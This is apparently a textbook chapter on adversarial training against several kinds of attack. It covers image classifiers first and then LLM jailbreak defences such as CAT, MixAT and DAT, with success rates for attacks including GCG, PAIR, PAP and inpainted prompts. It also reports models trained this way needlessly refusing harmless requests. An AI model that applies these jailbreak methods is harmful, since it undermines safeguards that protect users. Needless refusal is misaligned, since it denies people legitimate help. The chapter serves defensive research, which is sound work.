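If a model mostly resists attacks similar to those it trained on, the direct remedy is to train on more kinds of attack. The developer chooses the norms and budgets that define each kind, and the allowed set in the min–max objective becomes the union of the separate sets. The developer then needs a way to search the union without multiplying the compute, and one network may not be able to resist every attack in it.

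### Four ways to combine the attacks

*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) proposed the two simplest methods. "Max" training runs every attack on each image and trains only on the example with the highest loss. "Avg" training keeps all the examples and averages their losses. If three attacks raise an image's loss to 0.3, 0.6 and 2.1, the max loss is 2.1 and the avg loss is 1.0. Max training is meant to raise union accuracy, and avg training is meant to raise average robust accuracy.

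Both methods run each attack separately. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, instead combine the norms inside a single attack, which they call multi steepest descent (MSD):

1. Compute the gradient at the current altered image.
2. From that image, take one step suited to each norm. The ℓ∞ step moves every value by the same amount, the ℓ2 step follows the gradient for a fixed length, and the ℓ1 step changes only a few values with large gradients.
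3. Project each of the three candidates onto its own norm's budget.
4. Compute the loss of each candidate, keep the worst one, and repeat.

The search can start under one norm and finish under another, so it can reach points that no separate attack would find.

The textbook ℓ1 step changes only the single value with the largest gradient, which makes the attack very slow. Tramèr and Boneh designed an attack, SLIDE, that changes all the values whose gradients are in the top few percent. For a CIFAR-10 image, the top 1% is about 31 values. When they kept this percentage fixed during training, the model overfitted to the attack, so they drew it at random between 0.5% and 20%.

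The fourth method, extreme-norm adversarial training (E-AT), which Croce and Hein published in 2022, trains on only ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks, one at a time. The table shows the work per image for three norms and ten attack steps. The last column uses the earlier estimate that an attack step takes as much compute as two forward passes and a training step as much as three.

| Method | Attack gradient passes | Extra forward passes | Training passes | Total in forward passes |
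|---|---|---|---|---|
| One norm | 10 | 0 | 1 | 23 |
| Max | 30 | 3 | 1 | 66 |
| Avg | 30 | 0 | 3 | 69 |
| MSD | 10 | 30 | 1 | 53 |
| E-AT | 10 | 0 | 1 | 23 |

MSD uses a third as many gradient passes as max training, but still takes 2.3 times as much compute as training on one norm because it tests three candidates at every step. Reusing the winning candidate's forward pass for the next gradient would save about ten units. The published runs used more steps. On CIFAR-10, Maini and colleagues used 140 attack gradient passes per image for max and avg training, and 50 for MSD.

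E-AT can leave out ℓ2 because a model that resists ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks also has some ℓ2 robustness. For a linear classifier, as in the example at the start, the ℓ∞ damage depends on the sum of the absolute weights and the ℓ1 damage on the largest absolute weight. The ℓ2 damage depends on the Euclidean length of the weights, and the square of that length is never more than the product of the other two numbers. So if neither an ℓ∞ attack with budget ε∞ nor an ℓ1 attack with budget ε₁ can flip the answer, no ℓ2 attack with a budget below √(ε∞ · ε₁) can flip it. Budgets of 0.03 and 12 give 0.6, which is more than the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5. The budgets of 0.3 and 10 common on MNIST give 1.73, which is less than the ℓ2 budget of 2 used there. For deep networks the argument is only approximate.

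### Why robustness to one attack can exclude another

Tramèr and Boneh prove that for some problems no classifier can resist two kinds of attack at once. They reuse an artificial problem from Tsipras and colleagues, which has 10,000 weak features and one strong feature that is +1 or −1 and matches the label 95% of the time. An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 0.06 can reverse the weak features but not the strong one. An ℓ1 attacker with a budget of 2 can reverse the strong feature but has little effect on the weak ones overall, because shifting all of them by 0.06 would take a budget of 600.

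An input whose strong feature points to +1 and whose weak features point to −1 could be a +1 input after the ℓ∞ attack or a −1 input after the ℓ1 attack. Nothing in the input distinguishes the two, so any answer is right in one case and wrong in the other. The same holds with the signs reversed, so a classifier's accuracies under the two attacks always add up to 100%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature gets 95% under the ℓ∞ attack and 5% under the ℓ1 attack, while one that averages the weak features gets about 0.1% and 99.9%. Every classifier therefore averages 50% over the two attacks, the same as one that always answers "+1".

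They call such a pair *mutually exclusive perturbations*, and prove a similar result for ℓ∞ noise and small rotations or shifts. If the features lie on a grid, moving the picture hides the strong feature among the weak ones. A classifier can resist this attack by ignoring every position the strong feature might move to, which means 49 positions for shifts of up to three pixels in each direction. But it then depends on the weak features, which the ℓ∞ attacker controls. The average accuracy under the two attacks can exceed 50% by at most an amount that shrinks as the number of positions grows.

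The conflict depends on the attack budgets. If the ℓ1 budget were below 1, the classifier that uses only the strong feature would have 95% accuracy under both attacks. Tramèr and Boneh acknowledge that their distributions are much simpler than real data. Their proof shows that a conflict is possible, but its size on photographs has to be measured by experiment.

### The size of the conflict on CIFAR-10

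They trained wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 and an ℓ1 budget of 2000/255. Maini and colleagues later added MSD at the same budgets and tried to match the attacks used in the test. The figures are percentages.

| Training | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ℓ∞ only | 92.0 | 71.0 | 16.4 | 16.4 |
| ℓ1 only | 90.8 | 53.4 | 66.2 | 53.1 |
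| Avg | 91.1 | 64.1 | 60.8 | 59.4 |
| Max | 91.2 | 65.7 | 62.5 | 61.1 |
| MSD | 92.0 | 66.8 | 65.3 | 63.2 |

If there were no conflict, one network could match each specialist under its own norm and reach a union accuracy of up to 66.2%, the lower of the two specialists' results. Max training falls five points short of that, and MSD falls three points short. The conflict on real images is therefore much milder than in the artificial problem. MSD's two-point lead over max training is uncertain, because the max and avg figures come from tests on only 1,000 images.

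For the multi-attack models, union accuracy is also close to accuracy under the harder norm. If a model classifies an image correctly under one attack, it usually does so under the other too, which suggests that some images are easier to classify robustly. The max and avg models reached 100% accuracy on the training data, so much of the remaining error is a failure to generalize. Extra or generated images might reduce that error, but this experiment didn't include any.

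Training on ℓ∞ attacks together with rotations and shifts gave a similar result. Max training reached a union accuracy of 65.7%, compared with 8.7% for training on ℓ∞ attacks alone and 0% for training on rotations and shifts alone.

Union accuracy assumes that the attacker uses one kind of change per image. Tramèr and Boneh also tested attackers who mix two kinds, for example by using half of each budget. Mixing ℓ∞ and ℓ1 changes lowered the max model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 61.1% to 58.0%. This fits their proof that, for linear classifiers, such mixtures are no stronger than the separate attacks. Mixing ℓ∞ noise with rotations lowered accuracy more, from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST. Evaluations therefore need to include mixed attacks if attackers can combine changes.

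### Gradient masking on MNIST

Multi-norm training worked worse on MNIST, although MNIST is usually the easier data set. Networks trained on one norm, each tested against the norm it was trained on, had 91.1% accuracy under ℓ∞, 78.5% under ℓ1 and 71.8% under ℓ2. The max-trained network had 97.2% accuracy on clean images, 71.7% under ℓ∞, 62.6% under ℓ1 and 56.0% under ℓ2. Its union accuracy was 52.4%, almost 20 points below the lowest single-norm result.

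Gradient masking explains part of this gap. The table shows the percentage of images still classified correctly under gradient attacks and under attacks that use only the model's decisions.

| Training | ℓ1, gradient | ℓ1, decisions only | ℓ2, gradient | ℓ2, decisions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 66.9 | 15.0 | 78.1 | 14.0 |
| ℓ2 only | 70.4 | 89.7 | 74.7 | 81.7 |
| Avg | 66.3 | 68.6 | 77.7 | 64.6 |
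| Max | 72.1 | 69.6 | 75.7 | 59.7 |

Gradient attacks have more information than decision-only attacks and, as expected, do more damage to the ℓ2-trained network. On the ℓ∞-trained network, however, the decision-only attacks are far stronger.

Tramèr and Boneh traced this to the network's first layer, which had learned filters that output zero for any pixel value below 0.3. Most MNIST pixels are black, with a value of 0, so an ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 0.3 can't raise a black pixel above the threshold. An ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacker can raise a single pixel to 0.8 and activate the filter. But the filter's output is flat between 0 and 0.3, so its gradient at a black pixel is zero and doesn't show a gradient attack which pixels to raise.

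Max and avg training include ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, but these also use gradients, so the thresholds weaken them too. The network can therefore lower its training loss by keeping the thresholds. Under the gradient-based ℓ2 attack, the ℓ∞-trained network is more accurate (78.1%) than the network trained on that attack (74.7%). Gradient masking can thus occur outside single-step training, and a developer who combines norms should always include a decision-only attack in the tests.

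### How well multi steepest descent works

Maini and colleagues compared max training, avg training and MSD on all three norms. They used a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with budgets of 0.03 in ℓ∞, 0.5 in ℓ2 and 12 in ℓ1, and a small network on MNIST with budgets of 0.3, 2 and 10. The results are percentages.

| Data set | Training | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ only | 83.3 | 50.7 | 57.3 | 16.0 | 15.6 |
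| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 only | 90.2 | 28.3 | 61.6 | 46.6 | 27.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ1 only | 73.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Max | 81.0 | 44.9 | 61.7 | 39.4 | 34.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Avg | 84.6 | 42.5 | 65.0 | 54.0 | 40.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | MSD | 81.1 | 48.0 | 64.3 | 53.0 | 47.0 |
| MNIST | Max | 98.6 | 51.0 | 61.9 | 52.6 | 42.1 |
| MNIST | Avg | 99.1 | 65.2 | 60.1 | 39.2 | 34.9 |
| MNIST | MSD | 98.3 | 62.7 | 67.9 | 65.0 | 58.4 |

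MSD has the best union accuracy on both data sets, by 6.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 16.3 on MNIST. Max training does better than avg training on MNIST but worse on CIFAR-10, so a developer can't know in advance which will work better.

The other two methods also needed more manual adjustment than MSD. On CIFAR-10, they worked best when Maini and colleagues trained them with an ℓ2 budget of 0.3, not the 0.5 used in the test. On MNIST, they needed a larger ℓ1 budget, and max training had to stop after four epochs because it began to favour ℓ∞. Only 10% of the settings tried for max training on MNIST gave a union accuracy above 40%, while about 40% of those for MSD gave more than 50%. The MSD network also had fewer of the threshold filters that cause masking.

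The ℓ1-only model on CIFAR-10 is another case of masking. It kept 69.1% accuracy under ℓ1 PGD but only 8.4% under a decision-only attack. Tramèr and Boneh's ℓ1-only model didn't fail this way, so the details of the ℓ1 attack matter a great deal.

Results from different papers are hard to compare because the attacks differ in strength. The same MSD network on MNIST had a union accuracy of 65.2% under Tramèr and Boneh's weaker evaluation and 58.4% under a stronger one. Using up to ten random restarts lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 points for every model.

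### Interference among 21 attacks

Max and avg training become impractical when the list of attacks is long. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports training on 21 attacks: three norm-based attacks, 17 image changes such as snow, blur and JPEG compression, and one attack based on perceived similarity.

They first measured how the attacks interfere with each other. Starting from an ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 network, they fine-tuned on one attack after another for three epochs each and recorded how robust accuracy changed under all of them. The changes added up to −35.5 percentage points, so the losses slightly outweighed the gains. If the total covers all 441 pairs of attacks, the average drop is less than 0.1 percentage points, which is very weak evidence of a general conflict.

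Training on most of the 17 image changes made the network less robust to norm-bounded attacks, but training on a norm-bounded attack made it more robust to most of those changes. ℓ∞ training improved ℓ2 robustness, but ℓ2 training reduced ℓ∞ robustness. JPEG training reduced robustness the most overall. Training on the "pixel" attack even made the network less robust to that attack, so three epochs of training may be too few for reliable measurements.

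Their method, calibrated adversarial sampling (CAS), uses only one attack per batch and treats the choice as a bandit problem. A gambler facing several slot machines has to divide the plays between machines that have paid well and machines that are still mostly untried. CAS gives each attack a score with three parts:

- how fast the loss under that attack has recently been falling
- how the losses under the other attacks changed while training used that attack
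- a bonus for attacks that training has rarely used

For the second part, suppose the loss under blur falls from 2.0 to 1.8 between two blur batches, and four of the ten batches counted in that interval used snow. Snow then gets 40% of the credit, or 0.4 × ln(2.0/1.8) ≈ 0.04. The logarithm keeps attacks with large losses from dominating. CAS then draws the next attack at random, favouring those with high scores.

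They compared CAS with E-AT, which picks an attack more often when the model does badly against it, and with picking attacks at random with fixed probabilities. They also tested avg training and PCGrad, which computes all 21 gradients and removes the parts that oppose each other. The accuracies are percentages on CIFAR-10 after ten epochs of fine-tuning, and the times are averages over three data sets. The overall figure gives the three norms combined the same weight as the other 18 attacks combined.

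| Method | Clean | Average, three norms | Average, other 18 attacks | Overall robust average | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 82.90 | 31.13 | 35.88 | 33.51 | – |
| Random choice | 84.62 | 53.81 | 49.00 | 51.41 | 2,387 |
| E-AT | 83.56 | 52.86 | 50.14 | 51.50 | 2,391 |
| Avg | 84.56 | 53.47 | 49.46 | 51.46 | 47,241 |
| PCGrad | 84.44 | 53.78 | 50.36 | 52.07 | 47,824 |
| CAS | 85.26 | 52.91 | 50.67 | 51.79 | 2,408 |

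Using one attack per batch is about as effective as computing all 21 and takes a twentieth of the time. Choosing the attack with a bandit, as CAS does, adds little. CAS is 0.4 points better than random choice on the overall average, which is about the size of the variation between runs, though it has the highest clean accuracy. PCGrad has a slightly better overall average than CAS on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The comparison includes only averages, so it doesn't show how many images are classified correctly under every attack.

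RAMP, a method by Jiang and Singh, addresses the conflict between norms by changing the loss rather than the choice of attack. It penalizes differences between the model's outputs on two altered versions of the same image, one made under each of the two norms that conflict most. To preserve clean accuracy, it also combines adversarial updates with the parts of ordinary training updates that point in a similar direction.

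### Separate experts for separate norms

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Robust CurveMoE*, avoid forcing one set of weights to resist everything. Their network is a mixture of experts, in which some layers exist in several versions and a small router picks one version for each input. Training a separate network for each expert would be expensive, so they take all the experts from a curve between two networks:

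1. Train one network on ℓ1 attacks and another on ℓ∞ attacks. Call their weights θ₁ and θ₂.
2. Connect them by the curve (1 − t)²θ₁ + 2t(1 − t)ω + t²θ₂, where t runs from 0 to 1. Train ω with MSD attacks at random points on the curve.
3. Discard the points whose accuracy under their worst norm is more than two percentage points below the best point's.
4. From the rest, choose the best point for clean images and the best for each of the three norms.
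5. Use these as four experts in the three layers most sensitive to attacks, share the other layers, and fine-tune the experts and the router.

They compared the result with MSD and with ERMC, an earlier method that deploys a single network from such a curve. The CIFAR-100 models are WideResNets. The models for ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, are small vision transformers. The figures are percentages under AutoAttack.

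| Data set | Method | Clean | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | ERMC | 55.65 | 17.42 | 35.90 | 18.32 | 15.86 |
| CIFAR-100 | MSD | 54.72 | 24.85 | 33.16 | 17.63 | 15.21 |
| CIFAR-100 | Robust CurveMoE | 58.34 | 28.40 | 36.48 | 19.71 | 18.23 |
| ImageNet-100 | ERMC | 67.22 | 42.18 | 50.68 | 40.46 | 37.52 |
| ImageNet-100 | MSD | 69.90 | 62.10 | 49.80 | 38.20 | 35.84 |
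| ImageNet-100 | Robust CurveMoE | 73.58 | 67.62 | 54.34 | 41.96 | 39.65 |

The new method is best in every column, but its router gives an attacker another target. Zhang and Wang designed an ℓ∞ attack that pushes the router towards the ℓ1 expert and makes that expert fail. The attack reduced accuracy to 14.58% on CIFAR-100 and 38.18% on ImageNet-100, both below the reported union accuracy. The true union accuracy on CIFAR-100 is therefore probably below 15%, and the method may not beat ERMC and MSD there. A stronger attack might also lower the accuracy of ERMC and MSD, though neither has a router to exploit.

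Relaxing the limit in step 3 from two points to ten raised accuracy on ImageNet-100 under all three norms, including from 41.96% to 47.53% under ℓ∞. But accuracy under the attack on the router fell from 38.18% to 15.67%, so a developer who tuned this setting using only standard attacks would choose the less secure model. The comparison leaves out E-AT and RAMP, so it doesn't show that the method is the best available.

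### One learned distance instead of several norms

Perceptual adversarial training (PAT), which Laidlaw and co-authors published in 2021, replaces the list of norms with a single distance intended to match what people see. This distance, LPIPS, compares a network's internal activations on the original and altered images, and MultiRobustBench also uses it. The attacker may make any change that keeps the distance below a limit, which can include pixel noise, slight shifts and gentle colour changes. One training attack can therefore cover changes that no single norm describes.

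The attack follows the gradient of the classification loss minus a penalty for exceeding the distance limit, and increases the penalty's weight during the search. It uses a penalty because the allowed set has no simple shape, so clipping each pixel can't enforce the limit. Training on the resulting images then proceeds as in ordinary adversarial training. The distance can be computed from the activations of a separate, fixed network or of the classifier being trained.

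A separate network as large as the classifier adds two forward-pass units to each attack step, so ten-step training takes about 43 units per image, compared with 23 for training against one norm and 53 for MSD. A smaller network adds less, and using the classifier's own activations adds very little.

Laidlaw and co-authors tested PAT models on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-100 against five kinds of attack the models hadn't trained on. They reported more than twice the union accuracy of the next best model. The MultiRobustBench results partly support this, since models trained on LPIPS attacks led the worst-case leaderboard and resisted StAdv's spatial changes best.

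But at least one attack still defeated the leading models almost completely, and a model trained on three norms without extra images had higher clean accuracy and a better average score. PAT therefore suits a developer who expects spatial or colour changes and can accept lower clean accuracy. Its protection also depends on the network used to measure distance, which may assign a small distance to a visible change or a large one to an invisible change.

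### What a developer gains and loses compared with one norm

The CIFAR-10 results from Maini and colleagues give the clearest comparison, because all the models share one architecture. Compared with ℓ∞ training, MSD loses 2.2 points of clean accuracy and 2.7 points under ℓ∞ attacks, but gains 7 points under ℓ2 attacks and 37 under ℓ1 attacks. Union accuracy rises from 15.6% to 47.0%. If all attacks are ℓ∞ or ℓ1, the MSD model makes fewer errors on attacked inputs than the ℓ∞ model when more than about 7% of the attacks are ℓ1 (2.7 / (2.7 + 37)).

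Compared with ℓ2 training, training against several kinds of attack at once has a larger loss of clean accuracy, at 9 points, but raises union accuracy by about 20 points. A developer who expects few attacks may therefore still prefer the ℓ2 model.

A developer who already has a robust model may not need much extra compute. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, ten epochs of fine-tuning with one randomly chosen attack per batch raised average accuracy under the three norms from 31% to about 54%, and clean accuracy rose slightly too. Measuring accuracy under each norm before and after fine-tuning would show any loss under the original norm, which an average can hide. If the threat model limits the attacker to small ℓ∞ changes, training on other norms gives up some clean and ℓ∞ accuracy for protection that the model doesn't need.

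## The same choice for language models

Attackers usually want a chatbot to carry out a harmful request that it would normally refuse. A prompt designed to get past a model's refusals is called a jailbreak. Developers can train a model on jailbreaks, but they have to change much of the procedure used for images.

A language model's input is a sequence of discrete tokens, which are words or pieces of words, with no small step from one token to the next. An attacker who can append 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 has about 10⁹⁰ options. GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), a standard white-box attack, uses gradients to search this space and needs thousands of passes through the model.

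No norm budget captures "the same meaning" either, because adding the single word "not" reverses a sentence, while translation keeps its meaning despite changing every word. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues note in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) that a model can withstand an optimized attack and still fail when someone translates the same request or changes its tense. They define robustness by the model's output, which should not contain harmful content whatever the prompt.

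A model that refuses every request would meet that definition but be useless. The counterpart of lost clean accuracy is therefore lost usefulness, which includes refusing harmless requests.

### Matching the variants

| Image variant | Closest counterpart for text | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| PGD examples | Gradient perturbations of the model's internal numbers | CAT, CAPO, latent adversarial training |
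| Other models' examples | Attack prompts made in advance or on other models | Static version of MixAT |
| Augmented data | Paraphrased or generated prompts | PAP-AT, DAT |

The categories overlap more for language models than for images. For example, a persuasive paraphrase written by another language model is both augmented data that adds variety to the training set and an attack that the model in training can't influence.

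### Measuring usefulness and needless refusal

Attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets a harmful answer. To measure usefulness, most studies report scores on multiple-choice tests such as MMLU, which covers many school and university subjects. A model may refuse almost everything in a chat, even harmless requests, and still score well on these tests. As Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) point out in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, evaluators usually run the tests without the chat template, the formatting that marks text as a user's message.

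A model trained with R2D2, an earlier method that uses GCG suffixes, learned to refuse commands written in the style of its harmful training data. It refused "Tell me a story" but answered the same request when it was phrased politely. It also answered harmful requests that were phrased politely.

Two tests directly measure how often a model refuses harmless requests. Harmless, from Xhonneux and colleagues, has 40 simple requests in the style of the harmful ones, and XSTest has 250 chosen to provoke needless refusals. *AttentionSwitch* (2026), which proposes a different kind of defence, uses separate sets of 500 ordinary prompts and 250 that only look harmful.

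### Perturbing embeddings and hidden states

A language model converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, and gradients can change those numbers smoothly. In continuous adversarial training (CAT), Xhonneux and colleagues add a perturbation δ to the embeddings of a harmful prompt and limit its ℓ2 norm for each token. The limit is between 5% and 10% of the average size of an embedding, depending on the model. Ten gradient steps push the model towards a particular harmful answer, and training then minimizes:

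−log p(refusal | x + δ) + log p(harmful answer | x + δ) − log p(good answer | ordinary prompt)

The first two terms teach the model to refuse under attack. The third uses ordinary conversations to stop it from refusing everything. A related method, CAPO, needs no ordinary conversations. It measures how far the model has shifted from a harmful answer towards a refusal, compared with the original model, and aims for a shift of 1/(2β) in log probability. At β = 0.25 the target is 2, so the odds of refusal over the harmful answer should rise about sevenfold. A smaller β makes the model more robust but less useful.

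Latent adversarial training (LAT) perturbs the model's hidden states, the numbers passed between its layers. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) argues that the resulting examples cover too narrow a range of behaviour.

Perturbed embeddings usually match no real token, so it was unclear whether training on them would help against prompts that people can type. Xhonneux and colleagues tested five models with 2 to 7 billion weights on 40 harmful requests, and CAT made all five models more robust on average to text attacks. Fine-tuning one model with CAPO but without the perturbations gave no such gain. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) offers a partial explanation. In a simplified transformer, a bound on the error under prompt attacks gets tighter as the embedding perturbations used in training get larger.

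Making one adversarial example takes 20 forward and backward passes with CAT and 2,570 with R2D2. Xhonneux and colleagues estimate that CAT uses at least 299 times less computation over a whole training run. The measured difference in *MixAT* (2025) is only about tenfold, with about 13 GPU-hours for CAT and 128 for R2D2 on a 7-billion-weight model. R2D2 reuses old suffixes between updates, which may explain part of the discrepancy.

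The robustness results are less settled than the savings. PAIR is an attack in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request. Xhonneux and colleagues report that it succeeded 40% of the time against R2D2 and 10% against CAT on the same type of model. *MixAT* reports the reverse for released versions of both, with 7.5% for R2D2 and 42.5% for CAT. With 40 requests, each one changes the success rate by 2.5 percentage points, but that can't explain a reversal this large. The attack's settings probably matter a great deal.

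### Combining paraphrases with embedding perturbations

MixAT applies the embedding attack to a paraphrase of the harmful request in half of the training batches and to the plain request in the rest. The paraphrases use 40 persuasion strategies from an existing attack, PAP. PAP-AT trains on the paraphrases alone, and DualAT alternates between paraphrases and embedding attacks without combining them in one example.

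The table gives results for Zephyr-7B in percent. "Any" counts a request as broken if it succeeds when asked directly or under at least one of six attacks, so this measure is the counterpart of union accuracy.

| Training | PAIR success | GCG success | Any success | XSTest answered | MMLU | Cost ($) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.5 | 85.0 | 100.0 | 98.8 | 56.2 | – |
| R2D2 | 7.5 | 0.0 | 77.5 | 33.6 | 56.1 | 192 |
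| CAT, retrained | 55.0 | 12.5 | 67.5 | 50.0 | 54.5 | 20 |
| PAP-AT | 15.0 | 55.0 | 77.5 | 94.0 | 56.4 | 9 |
| DualAT | 15.0 | 10.0 | 22.5 | 47.2 | 56.1 | – |
| MixAT | 0.0 | 12.5 | 15.0 | 74.0 | 55.8 | 11 |
| MixAT with GCG | 5.0 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 56.4 | 55.9 | 80 |

Training on one kind of attack leaves a model vulnerable to others. R2D2 stops the GCG suffixes it trained on, but PAP paraphrases succeed 65% of the time. GCG still succeeds 55% of the time against PAP-AT, which stops the paraphrases. MixAT resists both PAIR and GCG fairly well without training on either. Adding GCG examples to a tenth of the training mix halves the remaining failures but makes training about eight times longer.

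MixAT costs less than CAT only because it ran for 300 steps instead of 760. Each MixAT step took about 50% longer.

The loss of usefulness is larger on the newer models. MixAT lowered the "any" rate from 90% to 25% on Llama 3 8B and from 100% to 7.5% on Qwen2.5-32B, but the share of XSTest requests these models answered also fell, from 98% to 40% and from 99% to 47%. On Qwen2.5-14B, MMLU fell by only two points while the score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, fell from 85.3 to 62.3, so MMLU alone understates the loss.

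These methods train a small set of added weights and leave the originals unchanged, so a developer can adjust the balance between robustness and usefulness without retraining by scaling the added weights down. On Zephyr-7B, scaling them to between 0.5 and 1 times their trained size kept good robustness with little loss of usefulness.

### Attack prompts made in advance

*MixAT* also tested a static version, in which all the adversarial examples came from the original model before training. The "any" rate rose from 12.5% to 25% on Zephyr-7B and from 25% to 52.5% on Llama 3 8B. (The 12.5% comes from the paper's text, while its main table gives 15%.)

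The fixed examples did clearly worse than fresh ones, but this is a weak test of ensemble adversarial training. The examples came from a single source, and the evaluation included white-box attacks, which ensemble training isn't meant to stop. A fair test would train on examples from several source models and evaluate only on transferred prompts.

### Generated prompts

Distributional adversarial training (DAT) is the closest counterpart to training on generated images. A diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text anywhere in a passage, receives the opening of a harmful answer and generates prompts that could have led to it. For each harmful behaviour, Hu and colleagues generated 1,000 prompts, ran them on the target model and kept the 16 most effective, to which they then applied CAT. With 100 behaviours in the training set, they had to generate and score 100,000 prompts before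 training started.

They tested the models on 100 harmful behaviours from another benchmark. The table gives results for Llama 3 8B as percentages. Best-of-N tries many random variations of a prompt, and Inpainting uses prompts from a diffusion language model. "Any" also includes repeated direct requests.

| Training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Inpainting | Any | XSTest answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
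| None | 39 | 30 | 99 | 98 | 100 | 66.0 |
| CAT | 4 | 13 | 0 | 88 | 88 | 46.4 |
| LAT | 9 | 15 | 0 | 94 | 94 | 44.4 |
| MixAT with GCG | 4 | 3 | 2 | 77 | 77 | 45.6 |
| Generated prompts only | 20 | 13 | 88 | 23 | 88 | 53.6 |
| DAT | 8 | 8 | 0 | 32 | 36 | 46.4 |

DAT's "any" rate is less than half of MixAT's, but almost all of that lead comes from Inpainting, which produced DAT's training prompts and is therefore an unseen attack only for the other methods. Without Inpainting, the separate rates imply an "any" rate of 8–18% for DAT and 4–10% for MixAT. On Qwen2.5-14B, the ranges are 5–8% and 5–7%. The comparison shows that earlier methods miss a large class of natural-sounding prompts, but not that DAT resists new attacks better than MixAT.

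Training on generated prompts without the embedding attack is not enough, as Best-of-N still succeeds 88% of the time. The quantity and quality of the prompts both matter, as they do for generated images. Going from 1 to 16 prompts per behaviour lowered Inpainting's success rate from 54% to 22%. Inpainting succeeded 61% of the time after training on the 16 least effective prompts, compared with 22% for the 16 most effective, at similar levels of needless refusal.

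XSTest scores from different papers aren't comparable. The same undefended Llama 3 model scores 66% here and 98% in *MixAT*.

### Putting more weight on the hardest examples

Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, keep the attack the same but change how training combines the losses. Their method, WARDEN, weights each example in proportion to exp(loss / T) and adjusts T during training. If four examples have losses of 1, 1, 1 and 3, the hardest one gets 29% of the weight at T = 10, close to an equal share of 25%, and 71% at T = 1.

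On Mistral-7B, this lowered CAPO's average attack success rate from 44.1% to 20.6% and barely changed the Harmless score. On Zephyr-7B, it lowered the rate from 22.6% to 12.1%, but the share of harmless requests answered fell from 97.5% to 47.5%. One version of CAT with WARDEN reached 0% attack success on Llama 3 8B but answered only 65% of harmless requests. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that reweighting known examples does not guarantee protection against substantially different attacks.

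The measured attack success rate also depends heavily on which attacks are used and how their results are combined. The released CAT version of Zephyr-7B has an average attack success rate of 5% over their four tests. *MixAT* adds three more kinds of rewriting attack and counts a request as a failure if any attack succeeds. By that measure, the same model fails on 70% of requests.

### A spam filter trained on two alterations

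Spam filtering is closer to image classification, because each message has a correct label. In *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026) trained BERT, a small language model, to detect spam in text messages. They altered a tenth of the training spam by inserting either visible letters or invisible characters, and added the altered messages to the training data. They then tested the filter on seven other alterations and compared it with a filter trained on all nine.

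The table shows the percentage of altered spam detected for four of the seven.

| Alteration | Ordinary training | Trained on two | Trained on all nine | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted letters | 95.2 | 98.5 | 98.7 | 0.2 |
| Added spaces | 94.1 | 96.4 | 98.7 | 2.3 |
| Reordered text | 86.5 | 94.2 | 98.2 | 4.0 |
| Look-alike characters | 41.3 | 79.7 | 99.5 | 19.8 |

The gap was at most 2.3 points for the five alterations most similar to inserting letters, but 19.8 points for characters from other alphabets that look like Latin ones. Salman and colleagues conclude that robustness carries over within a class of alterations but not reliably beyond it.

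The small gaps are weaker evidence than they seem, because the ordinary filter already caught at least 94% of spam with those five alterations, which left little room for improvement. Training on two alterations closed about two thirds of the difference between ordinary and full training for look-alike characters, but only half of it for added spaces. Robustness did carry over to look-alike characters, but detection started from a much lower level, and the filter still missed a fifth of these messages, which makes it easy to evade.

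Training on all nine alterations raised the share of legitimate messages flagged as spam from 0.30% to 0.82%. If 5% of messages are spam, the share of flagged messages that are legitimate rises from about one in 18 to about one in seven.

### Which image findings recur

Limited transfer between kinds of attack is the pattern that recurs most clearly, and it appears in both chatbots and the spam filter. Evaluators should be just as strict about which attacks count as unseen. *AttentionSwitch* trains on three kinds of prompt and tests on nine, but five of the six new ones are white-box optimization attacks, like the GCG attack used in training. Only the sixth, PAIR, is a different kind of attack.

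Single-step training looks more promising for language models than for image models, but the evidence is thin. Xhonneux and colleagues found that CAPO with one attack step made models about as robust as CAPO with ten, but slightly less useful. Because single-step training can cause catastrophic overfitting in image models, a developer should test a one-step language model with several text attacks before relying on it.

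The results above are for finished models, so they don't show whether robust overfitting occurs or whether early stopping would help. They also don't include a controlled test of examples from several source models. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) notes that earlier work had not studied PGD for models that score text, such as the reward models used in training chatbots. The largest chatbot model in these experiments has 32 billion weights, and the trade-off between robustness and needless refusal may differ in larger ones.
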